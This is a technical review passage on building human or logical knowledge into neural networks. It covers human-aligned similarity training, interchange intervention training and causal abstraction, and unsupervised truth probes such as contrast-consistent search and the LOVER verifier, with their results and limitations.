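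The students' uncertainty also matched people's response times more closely after training. People took about 2.0 seconds to choose when two pictures showed the same kind of thing and 3.3 seconds when all three differed. For triplets of three different kinds, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 before training to about 0.5 afterwards.

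The later study *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tested nine of the aligned networks and reached a similar result. The aligned networks predicted 57.9% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 48.0% for the original networks. They were also somewhat better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area important for recognising objects (an average correlation of 0.40, up from 0.35).

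High agreement after this kind of fitting is weaker evidence of a human-like network than it seems, because networks that work quite differently can reach nearly the same score. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compared twenty very different networks on THINGS. For eight of them, agreement with people ranged from 39% to 54% originally and from 56% to 60% with a fitted linear transformation.

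### One labelled picture per class

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether the new arrangement helps with other tasks by training a linear classifier on each fixed network's activations, using one labelled picture per class. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, across ten datasets that included birds, flowers and scenes. DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. With ten labelled pictures per class, the average gain was larger for larger ViTs, at 2.4 percentage points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L.

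They tested distribution shift with BREEDS, four tests in which the training and test pictures come from different subclasses. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. Every network improved on all four tests, and those that started out worst improved most. A ViT-B trained from scratch on AligNet alone did about as well as the other students on the two tests with the broadest categories. But with one labelled picture per class, its accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. The arrangement of broad categories seems to be enough for BREEDS but not for finer distinctions.

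BREEDS is a weaker test of distribution shift than it appears, because its pictures and AligNet's both come from ImageNet. The linear classifier never receives a labelled poodle, but the student has already trained on pictures of poodles, and the teacher may have put them in the same cluster as Dalmatians. The gLocal results are less open to this objection, since the human judgements covered only the THINGS pictures. On the BREEDS test with 13 categories, gLocal raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 from 65.3% to 71.9% with five labelled pictures per category.

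Results on unusual images were more mixed. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. On blurred or noisy images and on drawings and sculptures, it rose by less than 2 points, and the SigLIP networks became slightly worse. The effect on these robustness tests was negligible or harmful for SigLIP2, a newer network that performed better to begin with.

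Muttenthaler and colleagues say the gains in robustness are comparable to those of the best methods designed to improve it. The comparison in the preprint supports this only for adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it. On ImageNet-A, the aligned ViT-B scored 15.2% and an adversarially trained one 8.8%, but a ViT-B trained to fill in missing parts of images scored 37.4%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that classifiers can resist tiny deliberate changes to an image and still draw category boundaries very differently from people.

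### What the human judgements add

A student could improve simply because it learns from a large and capable teacher. To test this, the researchers repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP as the teacher, without the transformation fitted to human choices. They also fitted that kind of transformation directly to each student, with no teacher and no retraining. The table gives the average agreement on Levels for the same seven networks.

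| Triplets | Original | Linear transformation only | Unaligned teacher | Human-aligned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different kinds | 44.5% | 55.4% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Three of the same kind | 51.6% | 50.4% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Two and one | 86.7% | 90.0% | 91.4% | 93.8% |

On average, the unaligned teacher accounts for a little under half of the total gain on broad distinctions and about two thirds on the other two kinds of triplet, and the human judgements account for the rest. The results vary widely between networks. The unaligned teacher made DINOv2 worse at all three levels, so DINOv2's whole improvement depended on human judgements. The linear transformation alone reached 68.2% on the broad distinctions for SigLIP, almost the same as full training, but only 41.0% for ViT-B.

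The researchers also compared two student versions of the same ViT-B, one trained from each teacher. They chose 200 pairs of images whose similarity the students disagreed about most, with both images in a pair from the same ImageNet category, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the contents were. All 49 gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the human-aligned teacher's student represented as more similar. The other student seemed to rely more on features such as colour and style. But the researchers had told people to ignore such features, which probably favoured the human-aligned teacher's student.

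Human judgements helped much less on tasks other than similarity. When networks learned from one labelled picture per class, most of the improvement would have occurred without human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute it "in large part" to the teacher and the training method. The human-aligned teacher gave better results than the unaligned one in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, an effect that was statistically significant but usually small.

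The choice of triplets also mattered. Students did substantially worse when the program drew all three images completely at random, but drawing two images from one labelled ImageNet class and the third from another worked as well as using the clusters. Some of the benefit therefore comes from repeatedly comparing two similar images with a different one, and an unaligned teacher's clusters can also provide such triplets.

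For BREEDS, the argument that human knowledge matters is less direct. The original teacher improved after training on AligNet, and on one of the tests some students did better than the teacher had before that training. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the human part of the data matters more here than the teacher. But these results could also come from the students' own earlier training, or from learning on triplets chosen to separate clusters. A direct comparison of the two teachers on BREEDS would be more convincing.

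The 2023 study used no teacher, so its gains cannot come from one. As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced each human choice with a different object from the same triplet. The resulting transformation either changed nothing or made the networks much worse at other tasks. The content of the judgements therefore matters, although false judgements are a weak control. A stronger one would use another network's choices, which could be sensible without being human.

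### Distances and single hidden values

The 2025 study presents its results as a step towards more interpretable networks, and Google DeepMind (2025), where several of the researchers work, describes the work as progress towards more intuitive and trustworthy systems. The overall arrangement of the activations is easier to understand after the training. When the researchers plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, animals and food separated clearly from furniture, clothes and musical instruments. Before the training, the four networks' plots had looked quite different from one another.

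The AligNet loss does not give any single hidden value a meaning, because it depends only on dot products, which stay the same if all the activations rotate together. Suppose two pictures have the activations (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a dot product of 0.6. Rotating both by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.14, 0.99), and the dot product is still 0.6. If the first value had measured how animal-like a picture was, it would no longer do so after the rotation. Chen and colleagues used this freedom to turn the axes of a whitened layer towards named concepts, but the AligNet loss favours no particular rotation. The penalty on parameter changes keeps the network near its starting point, where the individual values had no assigned meaning either.

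Concept vectors may nevertheless become easier to find. If all animals lie close together and far from other things, a probe should need few examples to separate them. The better accuracy with one labelled picture per class supports this. But those classifiers test whether a category is easy to separate, not whether changing activations along a direction would affect only the intended concept.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) uses another method to look for separate dimensions. It gives a network the same odd-one-out task as people, then fits a new set of dimensions to the people's choices and another to the network's. The network's dimensions can help explain why it grouped two pictures together, but they are a summary of its choices, not values that it computes.

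### Similarity changes with context

A network with fixed activations always gives the same similarity for the same two pictures, whereas people's judgements depend on what else they are considering. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) added a context picture to the odd-one-out task. In one example, the context was a deer, and people chose a canoe as the odd one out, while a model that ignored the context chose a dog. Models that took the context into account agreed with people more often than those with a fixed transformation, even when they started from networks already trained on AligNet.

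Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores context, that similarity judgements may differ between individuals and cultures, and that human judgement has flaws a technical system would do better not to copy. The target itself is weak in this respect because similarity, unlike the fact that a dog is an animal, depends on the purpose of the comparison. A vet and a toy manufacturer, for example, might reasonably want different distances between a dog and a lizard.

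## Training hidden values to play the roles in a causal model

A causal model of a task lists the quantities that lead from the input to the answer and gives a rule for computing each one from those before it. This makes it more specific than similarity judgements, which can rearrange a network's activations without giving any single hidden value a role. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduces interchange intervention training, which uses a causal model to train chosen hidden units so that changing their values affects the answer in the same way as changing one of the model's quantities.

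### Swapping a value between two inputs

Suppose the task is to add three numbers, and the causal model first computes S = a + b and then S + c. Before training starts, the network's designer assigns S to a group of hidden units, H. Each training step uses two inputs, a base such as (1, 2, 3) and a source such as (4, 5, 6):

1. The causal model computes S for the source, which is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. It puts this value into its calculation for the base, where c is 3, and gets 9 + 3 = 12.
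3. The network processes the source, and the training program saves the values of H.
4. The network processes the base, but the program replaces the values of H with the saved ones.
5. The program compares the network's answer with 12 and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference.

The base input adds up to 6 and the source input to 15, so neither has the answer 12. The table shows four networks that all add three numbers correctly without intervention.

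| Contents of H | How the network gets its answer | Answer after the swap | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | adds c to H | 12 | 0 |
| a + b | adds a, b and c in other units | 6 | 36 |
| a + b | averages H with a second copy of a + b, then adds c | 9 | 9 |
| a + b, and also c | adds the two numbers in H | 15 | 9 |

A probe could read a + b from H perfectly in all four networks. The swap also detects whether the network uses H, whether it relies on a copy elsewhere, and whether H carries information that belongs to another part of the calculation.

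The loss adds up the errors over many pairs of inputs:

total loss = task loss + sum over pairs of L(causal model's answer after the swap, network's answer after the swap)

L is an ordinary loss function, such as squared error. The gradient flows back from the output into both runs of the network. The layers after H learn to use its value, and the layers before H learn from the source run to compute the correct value.

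If the swap loss is zero for every possible pair, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, which means each swap in the model has the same effect as the matching swap in the network. Researchers can rarely test every pair, so they usually report agreement under swaps, the share of sampled swaps after which the model and the network give the same answer.

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show that correct answers don't guarantee this agreement. The network computes whether two statements are both true, where each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. One hidden value is 0.45 × first + 0.05 × second, and the other is 0.05 × first + 0.5 × second. The network outputs "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1. Their sum is 1.05 when both statements are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so every answer is correct.

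Suppose the first hidden value comes from the input (true, false), where it is 0.45, and the second comes from (false, true), where it is 0.5. Both statements are then true in the causal model, but the network's sum is 0.95 and it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, and a single training step on one of them corrected all six.

Ordinary testing could not have found the fault. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves a stronger result for a simple image task. For any causal model an auditor infers from a network's ordinary answers, some network that gives the same answers will disagree with that model in at least 36% of swaps.

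### Pointing at digits

In the first of their three main experiments, Geiger and colleagues used images of four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top-left digit indicates which of the others is the answer: 0 to 3 means top right, 4 to 6 bottom left, and 7 to 9 bottom right. Some digits never appeared in certain positions during training (for example, 1, 2 and 3 were never at the top right), and the test images placed those digits in those positions.

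The causal model has one quantity for each digit. The researchers assigned each quantity to the matching quarter of an early layer in ResNet18, a convolutional network. They also allowed swaps between positions, such as copying the bottom-left quarter into the top right, because all four quantities are digits.

They compared this with two other ways of using the same knowledge. In multitask training, small classifiers train together with the network to predict each digit from its quarter of the layer. Data augmentation copies quarters of the pictures instead of the layer, and the causal model supplies the new answers.

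| Training | Task accuracy on new combinations | Agreement under swaps on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Multitask | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps within one position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Swaps within and between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Swaps and multitask | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Every version got at least 99% of its training images right, so the background knowledge made almost no difference to accuracy on familiar combinations. The large gain in generalisation depended on swaps between positions. These swaps probably helped because they put digits where the training images never had them. Data augmentation also did this, with almost the same result.

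The high agreement under swaps is weaker evidence of an internal "digit" value than it seems. Early layers of a convolutional network process each part of an image largely separately, so copying a quarter of such a layer is much like copying that quarter of the image. A network that solves the task should pass this test even if the copied quarter of the layer represents only lines and curves. This would explain why the network with data augmentation reached 92% without any training on hidden swaps. Geiger and colleagues also tried layers closer to the output, where an abstract value would be more plausible, but found this ineffective.

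### Following instructions

The second task, ReaSCAN, gives a network a command such as "walk to the yellow square" and a grid of objects, and the network must produce the right sequence of moves. The causal model works out the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the target, and computes its horizontal and vertical distance. The researchers assigned 25 hidden values to each property and 50 to each distance.

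The tests used four kinds of example that the network's training data lacked: yellow squares, small cylinders, targets to the south-west, and sequences of 11 to 13 moves (the longest in training had 10). Each cell of the table gives the share of completely correct sequences, then the agreement under swaps, both averaged over three runs.

| Training | Yellow squares | Small cylinders | South-west | Longer sequences |
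|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0%, 44.3% | 41.7%, 35.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 5.7%, 0.3% |
| Multitask | 76.9%, 68.4% | 39.5%, 45.8% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 9.1%, 0.2% |
| Swaps | 74.1%, 70.6% | 65.7%, 65.2% | 0.3%, 5.2% | 10.2%, 4.8% |
| Swaps and multitask | 80.4%, 70.7% | 74.8%, 75.3% | 14.7%, 11.8% | 25.8%, 8.5% |

Swap training alone clearly beat multitask training only on small cylinders. Combining the two did best on every test, but still failed on most of the south-west targets and longer sequences.

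Swaps may have given these networks practice with the missing combinations. If the program copies the colour from a command about a yellow circle into one about a red square, the network has to find a yellow square, and the causal model supplies the correct moves. Geiger and colleagues describe no step that excluded such swaps. Using the knowledge this way is legitimate, but they did not compare it with data augmentation, which would have been useful here too.

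### Comparing sentences

Accuracy and internal structure differ most clearly on the third task, MQNLI. It is a form of natural language inference, the sentence-comparison task that Li and Srikumar also used. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The causal model first finds the relation between the two verb phrases (eating stale bread implies eating bread), then uses it to find the relation between the sentences.

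Geiger and colleagues assigned the relation between the phrases to the activations above the first sentence's verb in BERT, a 12-layer language network. With swap training at layer 6 or later, both task accuracy and agreement under swaps were close to 100%. With data augmentation, which swapped whole phrases in the input, task accuracy was just as high but agreement was very low. Augmentation had taught BERT to answer correctly without making it store the relation in the assigned activations.

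The augmented network may have computed the relation despite the low agreement. Attention moves information between words, so the network could have stored the relation at another word's position or spread it over several. Swap training makes a network easier to interpret partly because the researchers know which hidden values to examine.

The assignment also affects how well the network learns. In the ReaSCAN experiments, performance depended substantially on which hidden units the researchers chose and how they paired the inputs. Neither the causal model nor the theory indicates which choice is best.

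### Characters, blood glucose and test networks

Many language models process text as word fragments, which makes it hard for them to learn how words are spelled. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) assigns 16 hidden values to each character of a fragment and leaves half of the 512 dimensions free for other information. One task is to reverse a string. Here too, swaps can move a value between positions. If the program replaces the last character of "abc" with the first character of "def", the network should produce "dba".

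Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, used a causal model from medicine. It was a simplified version of a simulator that computes how food and insulin affect the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes. They built a network with a separate module for each of the simulator's 13 changing quantities, such as the glucose in the intestine. Swap training reduced the typical prediction error by about 16 mg/dL for glucose 30 minutes after breakfast and 23 mg/dL at 45 minutes, with smaller gains at one and two hours. (Glucose in people with diabetes usually lies between 40 and 400 mg/dL.)

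However, all the patients were virtual and came from the same simulator as the causal model. The swaps also supplied extra simulated outcomes, so part of the gain could come from the additional data. Esponera and Cinà warn that the method will impose a wrong causal model as readily as a right one. The swap loss has a separate part for each quantity, so anyone checking the network can see where it departs from the model.

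Swap training can also produce networks whose internal algorithm researchers already know. They can use these networks to test tools meant to discover how a network works, which is otherwise difficult because nobody knows the right answer. An older program, Tracr, converts a written algorithm directly into a transformer, but the result is unrealistic because most of its weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead used swap training to make 86 small transformers follow known algorithms.

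Ordinary swap training never swaps units to which the designer has assigned no quantity, so these units can still influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that this often happened in their networks, even when agreement under swaps was 100%. They therefore added a second loss, which swaps the unassigned units and penalises the network if its answer changes from the correct one. In the networks trained this way, the unassigned units had little or no effect.

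On these networks, ACDC, which finds the important connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. In earlier tests, which judged the tools against algorithms that people had worked out by hand, the two had seemed about equally good. But gradients in the trained networks were unusually small, perhaps because training had continued until agreement was perfect, and the small gradients may have put some gradient-based tools at a disadvantage.

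Even in these networks, the known algorithm is only an approximation. When Gupta and colleagues set unassigned units to zero instead of swapping them, the answers did change. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can create activations that no input would produce. Still, the result shows that a network can match an algorithm under one kind of intervention but not under another. Each network also performs only one simple task, so a tool that works on these networks might not work on a large language model.

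### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

Researchers also use swaps to study networks that were trained without them, where no particular units have been assigned to S. Distributed alignment search looks for a suitable place for S by learning a reversible map from a layer's activations to a new set of numbers. It swaps some of these numbers between two inputs, then converts the result back into activations. The map is usually a rotation, like the one in concept whitening, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

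Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction a perfect match exists between almost any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof considers only swaps that use values from real inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, though perhaps an infinite one, as texts and digital images do.
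- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
- Some activations in each layer lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's quantities in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

Suppose a network sums three numbers by adding b and c first, so it never computes a + b. Its activations for (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) still differ, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify each input from them and label it with S = 3 or S = 9. After the swap, the map has to convert "S = 9, and everything else from (1, 2, 3)" back into activations. No real input has this combination, so the map can convert it into any unused activations for which the network outputs 12. The network then matches the causal model perfectly, even though the map has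 done the addition.

Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm first determines the order of the names, then chooses between them. With a flexible non-linear map, the Pythia language models matched this algorithm perfectly even when their weights were random. The two smallest models could also match it after training, although they never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the model answers correctly.

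In a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, the match to one of the three algorithms stayed near chance even with the non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity. More importantly, a map that had learned the name task failed on names it had not seen in training. The theorem proves only that a map exists, and its proof uses complete knowledge of the network and the inputs. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose many empty matches, though perhaps not all, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

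Philosophers had raised a similar objection to the idea that brains compute. If any mapping between physical states and the states of a program is acceptable, almost any object runs almost any program. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue for using generalisation and prediction to address which mappings should count. This seems a better criterion than simplicity alone. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), even some linear maps can connect unrelated features, and in one task such maps made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

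### What fixing the units settles

In interchange intervention training, the designer chooses H before training and the program copies H's values directly. No adjustable map connects the network to the causal model, so the theorem's construction can't be used. A network with random weights would fail the swap test, and a trained network that passes does so because of its own parameters. This answers the main objection as long as nobody changes H afterwards to improve the score.

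This training does not determine exactly what H contains. Suppose H holds a and b as two separate numbers, and a later layer adds them to c. After the swap, the network computes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the causal model requires, even though it had not yet added a and b at H. The loss is zero, and the causal model still counts as an abstraction, because the contents of H determine a + b. The early layer in the digit task probably passed for the same reason. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) attributes this weakness to the measure, which compares only the final answers and does not check the quantities or connections inside the causal model.

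A probe can supply part of the missing information. If it can recover a alone from H, H contains more than the sum. The designer can also shrink H to as little as a single unit, though one real number can still encode both a and b in its digits. Testing on numbers outside the training range would also help, since a network that memorised an answer for each combination should fail there.

*PLOT* (2026) also points out that agreement on the tested pairs is weak evidence of agreement on untested ones. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so even a million swaps cover a tiny share of those possible for a language task. The designer must also start with a causal model. People can write one for adding numbers or following simple commands, but for most of what a language model does, they know at most a few relations that its answers should satisfy.

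## Logical consistency inside language models

On nearly every subject a language model writes about, a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this relation to look for truth in a model's hidden activations. A language model learns to imitate text, including text that repeats common misconceptions, so it may write something false even when its activations contain enough information to reject it. If a probe could read this information, people could compare the probe's output with the model's answers.

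### A probe trained on one rule

Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both, and the researchers record its activations at the end of each text. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". For each question, the loss is:

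loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. Without the second term, the probe could satisfy the first by outputting 0.5 for every input.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
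| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get its final answer. In the first row the average is 0.7, so the answer is yes. Although the loss has the form of a knowledge penalty, training changes only the probe, so it can't make the language model more consistent.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one of the two answer words. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real ones. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models weren't misled by the added text.

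The last two rows of the table both have a loss of zero, so the loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "yes". The researchers reported results for whichever assignment was more accurate on the test questions, which requires a small amount of labelled data.

### Any feature can satisfy the rule

Suppose a probe detects whether a question has an even number of letters. For even questions it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0, and for odd questions it does the reverse. Every question then matches one of the last two rows of the table, so the loss is zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can reach zero loss this way using any property that divides the questions into two groups. Like a reasoning shortcut, such a probe satisfies the rule with the wrong concept.

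They also prove that another probe can match an imperfect probe's loss while giving any chosen set of answers. Wherever the imperfect probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the other probe replaces both probabilities with 1 minus their value. The pair 0.8 and 0.4 becomes 0.2 and 0.6, for example, which changes the answer from yes to no. The proof requires a corrected version of the loss, because the original version favours low probabilities and would give the second pair a loss of only 0.08.

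The proofs show that these probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three language models. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the last word perfectly.

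A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues admit that they can't be sure what this probe detects, since it might detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the proposed answer matches the one in Alice's opinion. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, unless Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

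In another experiment, the prompt contained examples in which Alice named the topics of texts correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the text in question. When that text was about a company, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes did well on other topics, so they hadn't failed to learn the task.

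The negation rule may have contributed little to the original results. Farquhar and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. Principal component analysis does not require the probabilities to add up to 1, yet the two methods agreed far more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Both seem to find whatever difference is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, which is the final word, but that the next most prominent difference need not be truth.

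A probe trained on correct answers worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations did contain information about truth, but the rule was too weak to single it out. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that further rules would be enough. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different groups and individuals believe, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

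### Rules that connect several answers

A verifier scores several solutions to the same problem so that a program can pick the best. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, used logical rules to train one, called LOVER, which works on questions with any number of possible answers. A language model first writes several solutions to a question, and a program groups them by their final answer. After each solution, the program adds either "This is a true answer." or "This is a false answer." A small network with two hidden layers reads the activations and gives each version a probability. Its training uses no correct answers, only three rules:

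- For each solution, the probabilities of the two versions add up to 1, and one of them is close to zero. This is the rule from contrast-consistent search.
- Solutions with the same final answer have equal probabilities.
- Only one final answer is true, so the probabilities of the "true" versions add up to 1 across the groups.

The last rule needs an extra loss term that penalises an even spread, because the probabilities of three different answers also add up to 1 if each is one third. As before, the language model itself doesn't change.

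The program can then choose either the answer with the highest total score across solutions or the answer from the single highest-scoring solution. If three solutions end in 12 with a score of 0.4 each, and one ends in 15 with a score of 0.9, the first method selects 12, with a total of 1.2, and the second selects 15. The table compares both methods with a simple majority vote and with the same verifier trained on correct answers. The results are averages over three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

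| Questions | Majority vote | LOVER, added scores | LOVER, best single score | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 69.7% | 74.8% | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| Artificial arithmetic problems (iGSM) | 41.5% | 45.3% | 38.7% | 47.5% |
| Yes-or-no general knowledge (HotpotQA) | 80.4% | 81.5% | 78.9% | 83.2% |
| Multiple choice in four subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 49.6% | 52.9% | 50.8% | 53.0% |

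Adding up the verifier's scores for each answer was better than voting by 3.3 points on average, and in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. But this method also counts votes, since an answer with more solutions has more scores to add. Picking the answer with the best single score, which relies on the verifier alone, was about one point worse than voting. The verifier therefore seems useful as an addition to voting but not as a replacement for it.

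Wang and colleagues removed the rules one at a time, using the Mistral model and the school mathematics questions. A majority vote scored 43.8% in the same setting.

| Rules used | Added scores | Best single score |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 53.1% | 50.4% |
| Without the negation rule | 51.8% | 34.8% |
| Without the rule within groups | 52.8% | 44.2% |
| Without the rule between groups | 50.0% | 38.1% |

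Removing a rule clearly lowered the individual scores, although voting made up for most of the loss. The rule within groups helped least, perhaps because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The individual scores also depended heavily on the layer. The verifier scored 50.4% with activations from layer 20 and 32.2% with activations from layer 25, and a user with no correct answers to check against would have no obvious way to choose between layers.

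On six unfamiliar sets of reasoning problems, LOVER averaged 49.3%, compared with 40.1% for voting. However, a method that uses only the probabilities of the words in the model's answers averaged 48.2%, so most of the gain over voting didn't require hidden activations.

### Whether more rules identify the truth

The added rules exclude some of the wrong features that Farquhar and colleagues found. "Banana" and "Shed" are the same for every answer to a question, so a verifier that detected them would label all the answers true or all false, which breaks the rule between groups. If there are at least three answers, the rule also determines which verifier output means "true", because reversing the outputs would make all but one answer true.

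The argument about arbitrary features still applies in a narrower form. The verifier can satisfy all three rules perfectly by marking any one final answer to each question as true, such as the largest number, and all the others as false. If a question has three answers, the first two rules allow eight ways of marking them true or false, and the rule between groups reduces these to three. Over ten questions, the number of perfect solutions falls from about a billion to 59,049, only one of which is correct for every question.

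Both the answer Alice prefers and the most common answer would satisfy the rules. The second possibility matters more in practice, because a verifier that had learned to recognise common answers would often be right. For yes-or-no questions, the third rule adds little to the rule about negation, because there are only two answers.

The rule between groups is also false when every solution is wrong. Wang and colleagues report that ten solutions from a Qwen model included a correct one for about 91% of school mathematics questions. On the rest, the rule trains the verifier to label a wrong answer as true, which would happen more often with weaker models or harder questions.

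The results on labelled questions are good evidence that LOVER is useful for choosing among answers. Wang and colleagues don't report a test with a distraction such as Alice's opinion, so the results aren't evidence that LOVER can separate truth from a widely held or strongly stated opinion. They also don't compare it with contrast-consistent search, which would have been possible on the yes-or-no questions, or with principal component analysis, which would show how much the rules add to using the activations alone.

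### Pulling BERT towards an ontology

Using background knowledge to train the language model itself can change the model's answers. *Enhancing Question Answering by Injecting Ontological Knowledge through Regularization* (Goodwin and Demner-Fushman, 2020) describes an early example, OSCR, which was used while training BERT on Wikipedia. OSCR takes its knowledge from ConceptNet, the database of links between words that Li and Srikumar had used for their named neurons. It uses a published list of vectors, one for each ConceptNet entry, rather than applying ConceptNet's relations as rules. Related entries tend to have vectors that are close together.

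BERT splits text into words and word fragments, whereas an entry may be a phrase such as "Spanish Civil War". A program finds each such phrase in a training sentence, and a small added network combines the activations for its words into one vector, c. The penalty for a sentence is:

penalty = average distance between Wc + b and e

Here e is the published vector for the phrase, and W and b are learned parameters that map BERT's vector into the same space. The penalty falls when BERT's activations for "Spanish", "Civil" and "War" contain enough information to reconstruct the vector for the whole phrase. BERT continues its ordinary training at the same time, filling in missing words and judging whether one sentence follows another.

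Goodwin and Demner-Fushman then trained BERT further on four tasks, with and without the penalty in the first stage.

| Task | Without OSCR | With OSCR |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more plausible cause or effect (CoPA) | 55.2% | 73.6% |
| Choosing the right ending for a story | 74.2% | 88.0% |
| Matching patients' questions with standard ones | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| Finding answers in a given text (SQuAD) | 86.6% | 86.5% |

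OSCR produces large gains on the two tasks that need everyday knowledge, but none on SQuAD, where the answer is already in the text. The medical gain amounts to nine of 302 test questions. The paper's summary reports gains of 33.3%, 18.6% and 4%, but these are relative to the original scores. The OSCR scores are also from the best variant for each task, and the variants' scores differed widely, ranging on CoPA from 59.2% to 73.6% depending on how they combined the words and measured distance.

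It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the ontology. The published vectors combine ConceptNet with three other sources that contain statistics about which words occur together. A control with vectors made only from text would have separated the ontology's effect from that of these statistics. BERT's score of 55.2% without OSCR was also close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a model with longer training might have gained less. Goodwin and Demner-Fushman measured only the answers, so their results don't show whether BERT's hidden activations became easier to interpret.

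### Facts and rules in the model's answers

Language models can contradict themselves on simple questions. Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) trained smaller models to avoid such contradictions. They applied the semantic loss to the probability that the model answers "yes" to a question, so their penalty acts on outputs. Training with this loss still changes the hidden activations, but the loss doesn't require them to represent anything in particular.

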